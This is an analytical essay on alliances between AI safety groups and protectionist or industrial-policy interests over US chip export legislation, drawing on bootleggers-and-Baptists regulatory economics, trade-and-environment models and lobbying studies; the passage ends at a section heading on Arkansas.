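# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and industrial policy or protectionist interests

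## Who allies with whom, and what each side wants

AI safety advocates ally with industrial policy or protectionist interests when the advocates support a law because they fear severe harm from AI, and the other side supports it for economic or strategic reasons. On 9 September 2025, for example, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, signed a letter asking the US Senate to keep the GAIN AI Act in that year's defence bill. The act would require sellers of advanced AI chips to serve American customers before Chinese ones.

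In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), Carson and Cass based their argument on chip scarcity and on China. They wrote that in late 2024 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had sold out its Blackwell line for about the next twelve months, and that chips for Chinese buyers use up the same memory and packaging capacity as chips for American start-ups and universities. The letter does not mention catastrophic risk from AI, and a reader could not tell from it which of the two men came from the AI safety side.

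Alliances like this are much older than AI. In the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, lasting regulation needs one group that supports it on moral grounds and another that profits from it. American debates over AI involve more than two groups.

### Four parties and their aims

Safety advocates are organisations whose main stated aim is to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from AI. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* puts American chip manufacturing first, with federal money for the industry, visas for skilled workers and lighter permitting. Next come stronger export controls (legal restrictions on selling specified goods to specified countries), a registry of cutting-edge chips, and "geofencing", hardware that makes a chip useless in an unauthorised country. Protection for whistleblowers, reporting by model providers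 on who their customers are, and cooperation among national AI safety institutes come lower on the list. Much of this is industrial policy, meaning government action to strengthen chosen domestic industries. The list doesn't show why the fund's staff chose these aims. They may hold them for their own sake, or they may have learned that such proposals are well received in Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation fits the definition less neatly. It works on current harms and national security as well as emerging risks, and the ten principles in its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* include maintaining America's lead and avoiding regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve an industry. But the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant to the group under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and most people in Washington would count the group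 on the safety side.

Trade hawks want to restrict trade with China for reasons of power and security. David Feith, formerly the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that computing power will probably decide the contest over AI, and that Congress should pass a package of bills to keep the American lead. Cass wrote in *Trump's reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder* that the goal is "as large of a lead as possible". His think tank, American Compass, proposes in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* to ban sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, give more resources to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, require chips to report their location, and set up secure channels for reporting violations. The safety fund also wants support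 for the bureau and some way of tying chips to a location.

Safety advocates and the hawks disagree about domestic regulation. Feith (2026) told senators that export controls are consistent with "light-touch" regulation of American companies. He cited Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, as a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but used this safety argument to support a conclusion about China. The hawks' support for light-touch regulation offers little to anyone who fears a catastrophe that starts in an American laboratory.

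National champions are domestic companies that a government favours as its country's leaders in an industry. They want markets, supplies and an edge over rivals, and they do not all take the same side. Nvidia lobbied hard against the GAIN AI Act, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that keeping Chinese firms dependent on American chips matters more than limiting sales. American Compass also claims the label "America First", so both camps drew arguments from industrial policy. Companies that buy chips stood to gain from the bill, and in October 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Microsoft's policy lead had called a revised version "really positive". The big AI laboratories issued no formal statements, and Chris MacKenzie of the same group suggested this was because Nvidia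 "can move you to the back of the line".

A safety group and a company can support the same bill when the burden falls on the company's supplier or rival, but this is much less likely when it falls on the company itself. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) described technology companies and investors preparing to fight practical controls on AI, whatever the motive for the controls.

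Labor protectionists are unions and politicians who support limits on a technology or on trade to protect existing jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Lorena Gonzalez, co-chair of an AI task force at the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, expected AI to mark the labor movement as the North American Free Trade Agreement did in the 1990s. The federation's demands are milder than that comparison suggests. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) lists human review of automated decisions, a ban on surveillance that helps employers break unions, retraining, and intellectual property rights for creative workers. These demands would mostly regulate how employers use AI rather than keep it out, so the term "protectionist" fits the federation only loosely.

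Unions and safety advocates both oppose preemption, a federal law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Union leaders criticised that part of President Trump's AI framework in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), and the AFL-CIO has attacked efforts to shield the industry from liability and oversight. The same union leaders disliked the framework's faster permits for data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants lighter permitting for chip factories and more skilled immigration, so the alliance might not survive disagreements over how to build up the industry. The alliance is also fairly new. In 2024 Arnold and Toner placed many of those who feared catastrophe close to techno-libertarians and national security hawks, and placed labor's concerns in a rival camp focused on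 present harms.

### Why they meet over computing power

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data or algorithms, but computing power requires physical chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) named four properties that make computing power a good place for governments to intervene. Inspectors can detect large-scale training because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. Officials can measure computing power and verify the figure. A few companies control the main steps of chip production.

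According to American Compass, three American companies account for over 75 percent of advanced chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 80 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. A government that can influence those firms has leverage over nearly everyone who trains a large model.

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips, can serve quite different purposes. Trade hawks see it as a measure against smuggling, and Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to China through 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund classes location checks as nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading.

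The GAIN AI Act shows one limit of the overlap. Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. When chips are scarce, a bill that moves them from Chinese buyers to American ones gives more compute to the laboratories already closest to the frontier. Carson presented this as the purpose. If the country wants its laboratories to build the best AI, he said in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, it should "sell the chips to U.S. labs first". That is a good argument for a trade hawk, but a safety advocate who thinks the frontier is moving too fast would have trouble with it.

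How much chip controls achieve toward the hawks' own goals is also open to dispute. Chatham House expected in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smuggling undermines them. Feith sees the smuggling as a sign that the controls are having an effect, since people don't smuggle what they can easily make at home. Sastry and colleagues argue that even perfectly enforced controls would have limits, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability and some dangerous specialised models need little compute anyway.

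### Degrees of coalition

The loosest kind of coalition is parallel support, where groups back the same text without acting together. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund independently endorsed the Chip Security Act on national security grounds. In August 2026, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to add the same bill and two others to the defence bill. No safety group signed their letter. The Foundation for American Innovation published it in *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), with its appeal to "the wider conservative coalition".

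Signing a joint letter is a bigger commitment, because every signatory answers for the wording. Carson and Cass signed another later in autumn 2025, with Feith and other former national security officials. On the labor side, the Economic Policy Institute and three partners, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, led 40 organisations in a 2026 letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, added its name only after Congress had the letter (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026), which is about the lightest way to join one.

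Shared lobbyists or funders connect groups less visibly. Americans for Responsible Innovation names Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic firm, among its supporters, and Omidyar Network (2020) named American Compass among its grantees. Both organisations behind the September 2025 letter have therefore received money from the same funder. This proves little, because Omidyar Network was on course to make about 100 grants on economic policy by the end of 2020, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says that it operates independently of its donors. Other donors are anonymous. Transformer reported, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, that the safety group Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming its donors.

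The closest form of alliance is a negotiated common text, in which the parties trade clauses until each can support the whole. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate one in March 2026, a declaration of 34 principles on AI whose backers ranged from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration has no legal force. Bargaining over legislation is much harder to see. The wording of the GAIN AI Act changed in October 2025, in a fight that Transformer described as "happening behind closed doors".

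### How a measure gets into the defence bill

Most of these efforts have aimed at the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises the Pentagon's spending but does not itself provide the money. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with an NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Because of this record, it is called a "must-pass bill", and legislators often try to attach unrelated measures to it.

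Members of Congress can add a measure to the annual defense bill at several points. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version and amend it in meetings called markups. In the House committee, a member whose amendment falls under another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The Senate committee does most of this work in closed session. On the House floor, a special rule determines which amendments members may offer, sometimes hundreds of them, and members approve many in batches. In the Senate, the committee chair can also combine provisions into one package, called a manager's amendment. The GAIN AI Act took this route in 2025. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), its text was in Chair Roger Wicker's package while Sacks was urging Republican senators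 to drop it. Finally, negotiators from both chambers agree on a single version, which each chamber votes on without being able to amend it.

A few chairs and negotiators therefore decide most of what a coalition cares about, and they can drop a provision without a recorded vote against it. Chairs from outside the armed services committees also matter. In December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding chip bills to the defence package. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Opponents can use the bill too. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised a letter in which 280 state lawmakers, 176 of them Democrats and 103 Republicans, objected to using the NDAA to preempt state AI laws.

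### Policy outcome and credibility

An alliance can affect both the law and the reputation of the safety groups that join it. The policy outcome includes whether a measure passes, what its text does, whether officials enforce it and whether it lasts. Success on one does not guarantee the others. The Biden administration completed its AI Diffusion Rule, a broad scheme for controlling chip exports, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. On enforcement, Feith told senators that additions to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign buyers, were on track in 2026 to be the fewest in a decade, even as evidence of smuggling mounted.

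For safety groups, credibility means being believed by legislators, the public, experts and foreign governments, and the same words can affect each audience differently. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the GAIN AI Act "America First, for AI", a phrase well suited to Republican senators. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The spokesperson was responding to Congress and did not mention safety groups. Still, a group that wants both chip controls and international cooperation on AI may one day need Chinese officials to listen to it.

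Tracing either outcome back to a coalition is difficult. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, so nobody can identify a vote that a safety group's endorsement changed. When the Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to close a loophole in the chip controls, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the GAIN AI Act. Coalitions had been asking for tighter controls for more than a year by then, but the scandal may have had more influence than all their letters. Groups also tend to support bills that already look likely to pass, so a good record alongside allies may reflect skill at choosing such bills.

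An alliance's effect on a safety group's credibility is hard to measure because groups often change their message when they change allies. If experts trust a safety group less after it signs a letter about Chinese competition, they may dislike its allies, or they may have noticed that the letter omits the danger the group exists to prevent. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the ally while keeping the message fixed, which almost never happens in real alliances.

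## What economic theory predicts

Bruce Yandle developed his theory after a government job left him confused. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed regulations that other federal agencies had proposed. He hoped to save the country a good deal of money by teaching regulators about supply and demand. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that many regulators already knew their economics and that the industries they regulated did not always oppose the costly rules. Some industry representatives were afraid that Yandle and his colleagues would get rid of the rules.

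Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) argues that regulators try to avoid making mistakes, limit the work of enforcing rules, and avoid upsetting legislators whose districts have something to lose. They therefore favor simple, uniform rules, which are easier to write and enforce, even when those rules waste other people's money. Companies and unions, in this account, want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully written rule can give them that while the public believes it serves everyone.

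Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they removed legal competitors for one day a week. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often where the public already worries about something, as it did about alcohol, and the "solution" moves money from one group to another, here from bartenders to bootleggers.

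Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle set out more exactly what each side contributes. The Baptists supply a moral case that voters can see, so a politician can support the rule without appearing to work for a business. They also watch whether officials enforce the rule, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers pass some of their expected profits to the politicians. They also care about the rule's details. They support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but they would never support a ban on drinking it, which Baptists might, because they would lose customers.

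This last point matters most for a moral group choosing its allies, because it predicts how a law will change when somebody else pays for it. Yandle listed some signs to look for: rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, tougher limits for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. His main example was the 1977 requirement that new coal-fired power plants install scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. He also pointed to consumer groups that urge caution in approving new drugs, which helps companies whose drugs are already approved.

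Voters could in principle punish politicians for this, but the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) gives two reasons why they rarely do. The first is rational ignorance. A single vote almost never decides an election, so studying the details of regulation isn't worth a voter's time, though voters still want some assurance that the government is doing right. The second is that the gains go to a few people who notice them, while the costs are spread over many who don't. The paper also distinguishes coalitions in which the two sides pursue the same goal separately, those in which bootleggers support Baptist groups, and those that government officials put together. Yandle's mechanism doesn't require a deal, so a safety group and a trade hawk that supported the same chip bill without coordinating would fit the first type.

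### Stigler, Peltzman and the need for a moral case

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that a theory of regulation should explain which interest groups capture the regulator, since many try. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he concluded that the groups that succeed are small and well organised, and lobby the legislators with power over their industry.

Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that no group can get everything it wants, because politicians also need the votes of the people who pay for a rule. Politicians therefore balance these demands and serve at least part of the public interest. Later economists expressed this as a "support function", in which a politician chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the interest groups' welfare and everyone's welfare. *Noncooperative Versus Cooperative Endogenous Domestic and Trade Policies with Environmental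 Externalities*, a dissertation chapter on trade policy, explains this approach.

Yandle called his own theory a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. Their accounts don't easily explain why a small charity with little money and few votes would matter. Yandle replied that neither a moral argument nor campaign money can win a regulation alone: "It takes both." He didn't think the two were equally strong, though. *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that bootleggers alone will probably do better than Baptists alone. It quotes a 2014 book by Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith that compares moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze".

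The theory predicts that AI safety advocates will seldom win alone, that they will win more often with a paying ally, and that the ally will want a say in the wording. It does not quantify these predictions. It also predicts that a law supported by both groups will last. Yandle thought four things could shift the demand for such a law: new technology, population movements, unexpected changes in the price of labour or materials, and new information that shows voters what they are paying. For instance, microwave and satellite links made the AT&T telephone monopoly less valuable, partly to AT&T itself, which saw better opportunities in fields it was barred from entering. AI rules based on computing power may be unusually exposed to new technology because algorithms keep improving.

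### Shogren on paying the Baptists

In Yandle's story, the bootleggers pay the politicians. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, asked whether the bootleggers should also pay the Baptists.

In Shogren's model, the bootleggers seek rent, income that a firm receives only because a rule shields it from competition. The Baptists lobby for the same rule because they believe it is in the public interest. The bootleggers choose how much money, if any, to put into the Baptists' lobbying. Shogren found that the best amount for the bootleggers is above zero unless a certain set of conditions holds.

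An example with invented numbers, not Shogren's, shows why a company might fund a charity that supports the same rule. Suppose the rule would be worth $10 million to the company. Its first $100,000 of lobbying raises the chance of passage by 5 percentage points, which is worth $500,000. A second $100,000 adds only 2 points, because legislators have already heard from its lobbyists. Giving that second $100,000 to a respected charity would add 4 points instead, because legislators haven't yet heard the moral case. The company would have no reason to give if the charity responded by raising less money elsewhere, or if news of the gift destroyed the charity's reputation.

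Shogren concluded that the subsidy works as a "moral smoke screen" because it makes rent-seeking very hard to tell from public-interest lobbying, so researchers' existing estimates of rent-seeking may well be too low.

A company's gift to an AI safety group is some evidence that the company expects to profit, but not that the group has changed its views. In the model, the Baptists want the rule before anyone pays them, which is what makes them worth paying. A sincere group can therefore still be a smoke screen. Company funding also affects which sincere groups have the money to be heard. If companies fund the advocates whose proposals suit them, the proposals that reach Congress will lean towards the companies, even though nobody has said anything they don't believe. This would be difficult to detect from any one group's conduct, and outsiders can't begin to check where a group does not publish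 its donors.

Zywicki (2002), in *Baptists?*, doubted that the Baptists' motives were so pure. He reasoned that environmental groups acting in the public interest would want policy to follow the best science, would be willing to compromise, and would consider cheaper ways of protecting the environment than traditional rules. He concluded that they failed all three tests and behaved like any other interest group. The tests are useful for assessing an AI safety organisation, but they don't separate self-interest from conviction very well, because someone who sincerely believes that a technology could kill millions of people might also refuse to compromise.

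### Environmentalists, tariffs and where the harm comes from

In papers from 1992 and 1994, Hillman and Ursprung asked when a moral group should side with protectionists. Both papers add environmentalists to a model of an election about trade policy.

In Hillman and Ursprung's model, one candidate or party stands for free trade and the other for protection. Their positions are fixed, so nobody can bargain over the platform. Industry groups, which care only about profits and incomes, and environmental groups, which care only about pollution, choose which candidate to fund. More money raises a candidate's chance of winning. Hillman and Ursprung explain in *Greens, Supergreens, and International Trade Policy* (1994) that they assumed trade policy was the only tool available, so a pollution tax is not an option and every choice is second best or worse.

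In this setting, environmentalists who care only about pollution in their own country support free trade if the pollution comes from factories, because imports replace some domestic production. If it comes from using the product, they support protection, because a tariff raises the price and people buy less. Environmentalists who care about pollution in both countries, whom Hillman and Ursprung called "supergreens", also support protection.

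In a survey of research on trade and the environment, Sturm (2003) also describes how environmental lobbies in different countries could gain by coordinating. When environmentalists in each country care only about local factory pollution, each lobby supports free trade at home. Their interests conflict because each is in effect trying to send the dirty production to the other country. Both would do better if they agreed to support the protectionist party in both countries.

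Protectionists can therefore be good or bad allies for the same environmental group, depending on facts about the pollution. Hillman and Ursprung advised environmentalists to check whether their position on trade is consistent with their environmental aims, since the strategic situation can make them "potential bedfellows" of people with less pure motives.

Most people who fear a catastrophe from AI resemble the supergreens, because they expect a disaster that began in one country to reach the others. They therefore care about the total amount of dangerous development. A tariff appeals to supergreens because it reduces total environmental damage, but a chip measure might not reduce total dangerous development. If it only moves scarce chips from Chinese buyers to American ones, as Brad Carson hoped the GAIN AI Act would, the total stays about the same. A safety group would then need a different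 reason to support it, for example that American laboratories are more careful with each chip than Chinese ones, or easier for governments to regulate. Either might be true, but the safety group would have to argue for it, while a trade hawk could support the measure without doing so.

Conconi (2001), in *Green and Producer Lobbies*, added the tool that Hillman and Ursprung left out. Her model has two countries that trade with each other, both large enough to move world prices, and pollution that crosses the border. Governments may use a pollution tax, a tariff, or both. The game has two stages. First the green lobby and the producer lobbies each tell their government how much they will contribute for every possible policy. Then the government picks the policy that gives it the highest value of

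G = aW + C

where W is the welfare of all citizens, C is the total of the lobbies' contributions, and a is the weight that the government puts on welfare. A government with a high a is hard to sway. The lobbies cannot make agreements with each other, and when Conconi calls them allies she means only that they push in the same direction.

A tax on domestic factories causes leakage because it raises the world price of their goods, so foreign factories produce more and some of their pollution drifts back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax of $1 per unit raises the world price by 40 cents. Domestic producers are then 60 cents worse off per unit and foreign producers 40 cents better off. If both respond equally strongly to price, domestic output falls by 60 units for every 40 units that foreign output rises. If foreign factories also emit twice as much per unit, emissions fall by 60 at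 home and rise by 80 abroad, so the tax increases total emissions. A green lobby that cares equally about domestic and foreign emissions would have reason to join domestic producers in opposing it.

A tariff without a tax reduces foreign output but encourages domestic factories to produce more, and Conconi shows that this too can leave the environment worse off. Her main finding is that with leakage and only one policy tool, it is unclear whether greens and producers will be allies or opponents. If governments combine the tax with the tariff, or cooperate across the border, the leakage disappears and it becomes clear which they will be.

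The analogy with AI is loose, since chips are an input and nobody can measure how much danger each one adds, but it gives safety advocates a defensible reason to work with trade hawks. Strict rules on American developers might send some development abroad, and limits on foreign access to chips reduce that risk. The argument works only if the two measures are combined. David Feith's combination of tight export controls and light-touch rules at home corresponds to the tariff without the tax, the case where protection can increase the harm.

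Hillman and Ursprung's model ends with the election, and Conconi's ends when the government chooses a policy. Neither model includes later harm to a green lobby from its alliances, so neither can show whether an alliance is worthwhile for a group that expects to be in politics for decades.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no study estimates them for a real AI bill. A safety group can support one of two bills. Bill A, written the way the group wants, would remove 100 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of passing. Bill B, rewritten to suit an ally, would remove 60 units and has a 40 percent chance. The expected gain is 10 units for Bill A (100 × 0.10) and 24 for Bill B (60 × 0.40). Both of Yandle's effects appear in this example, because the ally's support raises the chance of passage and its influence over the details reduces the harm removed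 by 40 units.

The alliance is ahead by 14 units, so it is worthwhile unless it loses the group more than 14 units elsewhere. Suppose the group also hopes to pass a second bill, on another subject, that would remove 100 units. The alliance would be a mistake if it lowered that bill's chances by more than 14 percentage points, which seems like a lot for one joint letter. But a loss of credibility may affect more than one bill. If the group expects to work on five later bills of the same size, and each becomes just 3 points less likely to pass because fewer legislators trust the group, the group loses 15 units and would have done better on its own.

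Lasting support, by contrast, favors Bill B. If Congress would repeal Bill A halfway through the period that the 100 units cover, but paying supporters would keep Bill B in force, Bill A's expected gain falls to 5.

The calculation changes if Bill B is a weak law that blocks a stronger one on the same subject. Suppose that if no bill passes this year, a strong bill worth 100 units will come back later and pass with probability q. If Bill B passes, Congress regards the problem as solved and the strong bill never returns. Supporting Bill A then has an expected value of 10 + 90q, because there is a 90 percent chance that it fails and the strong bill comes back. Supporting Bill B has an expected value of 24 + 60q. The two are equal when q is about 47 percent, and if q is higher, the group should turn the ally down.

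Passing Bill B might also have no effect on the later bill's chances. The strong law would then add the 40 units that Bill B left out, and supporting Bill B would give 24 + 76q.

| Chance that a strong bill passes later (q) | Support Bill A | Support Bill B, which blocks the strong bill | Support Bill B, which doesn't block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| 50 percent | 55 | 54 | 62 |
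| 70 percent | 73 | 66 | 77 |

In the last column, the alliance is the better choice at any chance of a later bill below 100 percent. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how weak a given bill is can still disagree about supporting it, because they expect different things to happen next. The weakness of the bill also matters a great deal. If Bill B removed only 30 units and blocked the stronger law, the group should refuse once the chance of the later bill reached about 7 percent.

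Yandle's theory gives some reason to expect blocking. Yandle argued that a regulation produced by a costly political bargain is hard to reform afterwards. He was thinking of people who want to remove rules, but companies that profit from a weak rule have the same reason to resist a stronger version that would take away their advantage. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper, observes that companies generally want less regulation yet often join coalitions against removing particular rules. A safety group might reasonably count on its ally to defend Bill B and also expect that ally to oppose attempts to improve it.

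A group could put its own estimates into this kind of calculation before signing anything. The most important estimate, the chance of a later and stronger law, is also the one that enthusiasts are most likely to get wrong. People who expect a disaster to change the politics will think the chance is high. They may be right, but the disaster would already have done some of the harm that the law was supposed to prevent.

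### The theory as an argument against AI regulation

The investor Marc Andreessen used the theory of bootleggers and Baptists against AI regulation in a 2023 essay, and Yandle himself did the same in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. Yandle's main example was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in May 2023 asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the licences. Altman also signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle treated the warning as the Baptist part and the licensing proposal as the bootlegger part, since a company that helps set the standards has an advantage over those who must meet them later. He noted that the heads of Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too.

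Yandle conceded that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic". Besides licences, he worried about newer "sandboxes", where regulators and companies test products together. He expected firms to learn there what their competitors were building, and he thought this could weaken their incentive to invent. His article is about companies and hardly mentions safety organisations, and it casts Altman as both the Baptist and the bootlegger.

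The R Street Institute applies the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It says many of them are undoubtedly sincere but argues that this makes no difference to the outcome. In its account, AI companies have a motive to seek protection from competition because leadership has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and the price of generative AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Public worry about AI gives the companies a respectable reason to ask for protection, and legislators who don't understand the technology rely on them to explain it. R Street argues that the resulting rules will have compliance costs that fall most heavily on small firms and on firms that don't exist yet. It would prefer private governance, with competing standard-setters and insurers.

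Some of this is persuasive. Licensing tends to favour companies that already have lawyers, and R Street is right that advocates can help produce rules that do this without intending to. A safety group that read Yandle's list of warning signs would scrutinise any clause that exempted existing models or required a method only one company used.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory can be made to fit almost any law after the fact, because most laws benefit somebody who can be cast as the bootlegger. Yandle wrote that once people understand the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. In the case of the GAIN AI Act, the companies that buy chips could be the bootleggers supporting it, but Nvidia could just as well be the bootlegger opposing it, with David Sacks as its Baptist. Because the theory describes both sides, it can't predict which will win.

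The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory becomes even harder to test when critics allow the same person to be both Baptist and bootlegger, as Yandle does with Altman, or allow Baptists to be secretly self-interested, as Zywicki does. A fair test would name the company and the clause before the bill's text is final, then check whether the company paid for lobbying and got the clause.

In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the economist Dwight Lee describes a case that seems to go against the theory. Many places have laws against "price gouging", or raising prices sharply after a natural disaster, but it is hard to find anyone who profits from them. Local shops might like to keep out sellers from elsewhere, but the laws hold down the shops' own prices too. Lee's explanation is that voters are angry at price gougers and politicians know it, so no organised moral group has to campaign for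 the laws either. If he is right, laws can pass without the support of businesses that profit from them, and a safety group with strong public opinion behind it may need an industrial ally less than the theory implies.

A simpler objection is that a supporter's motive doesn't show that a rule is bad. Sunday closing laws, for example, should be judged by their effects. *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, cites Lovenheim and Steefel (2011), who found that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed these laws. That finding is a reason to doubt the laws as a road-safety measure, whether or not bootleggers supported them.

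R Street argues that safety legislation invites capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That may be true, but whether the capture is acceptable depends on that magnitude. A rule that removes 60 units of harm and costs consumers 5 units in higher prices is good even if a supporter backs it out of greed, but it is bad if the danger is imaginary. R Street does argue that one of the dangers, mass unemployment, may be overstated, and cites mixed evidence on jobs. It doesn't do the same for the severe risks that most concern safety advocates. Its preferred solution also has problems. It names credit-rating agencies as a model of private governance, but before 2008 those agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed.

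The theory also does little to explain when these coalitions fail. Yandle built it from existing regulations, and a bill that died in committee leaves much less to study. His account of what upsets a coalition is mostly about laws already in force. The George Washington University paper adds that the institutions that review regulations can either reinforce or counteract pressure from these coalitions. That is sensible, but it is of little help to a safety group assessing a particular bill.

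Lee suggests that opponents of a regulation may have their own Baptists, which could matter for AI. During the debate on President Obama's health care law, medical charities and professional bodies made a moral case for it, while other groups made a moral case that it would hurt the people it was meant to help. Public disapproval of more government control over private health care rose from 28 to 50 percent. The law passed with provisions that protected the drug industry's profits, but with far more hostility on both sides than its supporters had hoped. In the AI debate, opponents of regulation likewise appeal to medical progress, free enterprise or American strength. A legislator who can find moral cover on either side gets less from a safety group than Yandle's politician got from the Baptists, and a company has less reason to want the group as an ally.

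## Statistical studies of mixed lobbying coalitions

Economists have tested Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory against data on regulations, campaign finance and old Senate votes. Political scientists, mostly without referring to the theory, have studied the similar question of whether lobbying coalitions do better when they include different kinds of members.

### Moral cover and the return on lobbying

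Companies that lobby for private gain risk a scandal. Amazon, for example, cancelled a second headquarters in New York after a local outcry over $3 billion in subsidies. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, reasoned that a company runs less risk when it can appeal to health, safety or the environment. They therefore expected political spending to have more effect on "social" regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, than on "economic" regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Smith is Yandle's grandson and co-author, and is sympathetic to his theory.

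They combined two sources of data on 29 industries from 1998 to 2012. RegData, a database of federal rules, counts the restrictions in each agency's regulations and estimates how likely the text is to concern a given industry. Multiplying the two gives a yearly figure for how much that agency regulates that industry. The other source lists each industry's lobbying expenses and campaign contributions. The central equation, slightly simplified, is

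ln R = a + b₀·S + b₁·Δln L + b₂·(S × Δln L) + controls

where R is the amount of regulation, S is 1 for a social regulator and 0 for an economic one, and Δln L is the previous year's growth in the industry's cumulative lobbying. The theory concerns b₂, the extra response of social regulators.

In five versions of the equation, b₂ was between 0.18 and 0.22 for lobbying, and between 0.04 and 0.05 when campaign contributions replaced lobbying. All these estimates were statistically significant. In the version with the most controls, 10 percent more cumulative lobbying went with about 0.9 percent more social regulation and about 1.2 percent less economic regulation.

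McLaughlin and colleagues suggested that influencing social regulators costs roughly 80 percent as much as influencing economic regulators to the same degree. That is hard to accept, because their measure counts restrictions without showing who wanted them. An industry that lobbies the Securities and Exchange Commission and ends up with fewer rules may have got what it wanted, but one that lobbies the Environmental Protection Agency and ends up with more may have either won protection from its rivals or failed to block the rules.

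The direction of cause is also uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. Companies that expect new safety rules hire lobbyists, which would produce the same pattern without any moral cover. The paper argues that the correlation supports its thesis whichever way the cause runs, since threatened companies also have to worry about a public backlash. But a company can spend money resisting a rule without any Baptist being involved.

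The researchers also did not observe any Baptists, the groups that lobby on moral grounds. They inferred moral cover from whether an agency was classed as social or economic, and some of the classifications are odd. The Surface Transportation Board counts as social, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of the bureau that now enforces the chip controls, counts as economic. This coding would put a chip export rule in the category where moral arguments are supposed to be scarce, although they are common in the debate over chips.

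### Churches and liquor stores in Arkansas

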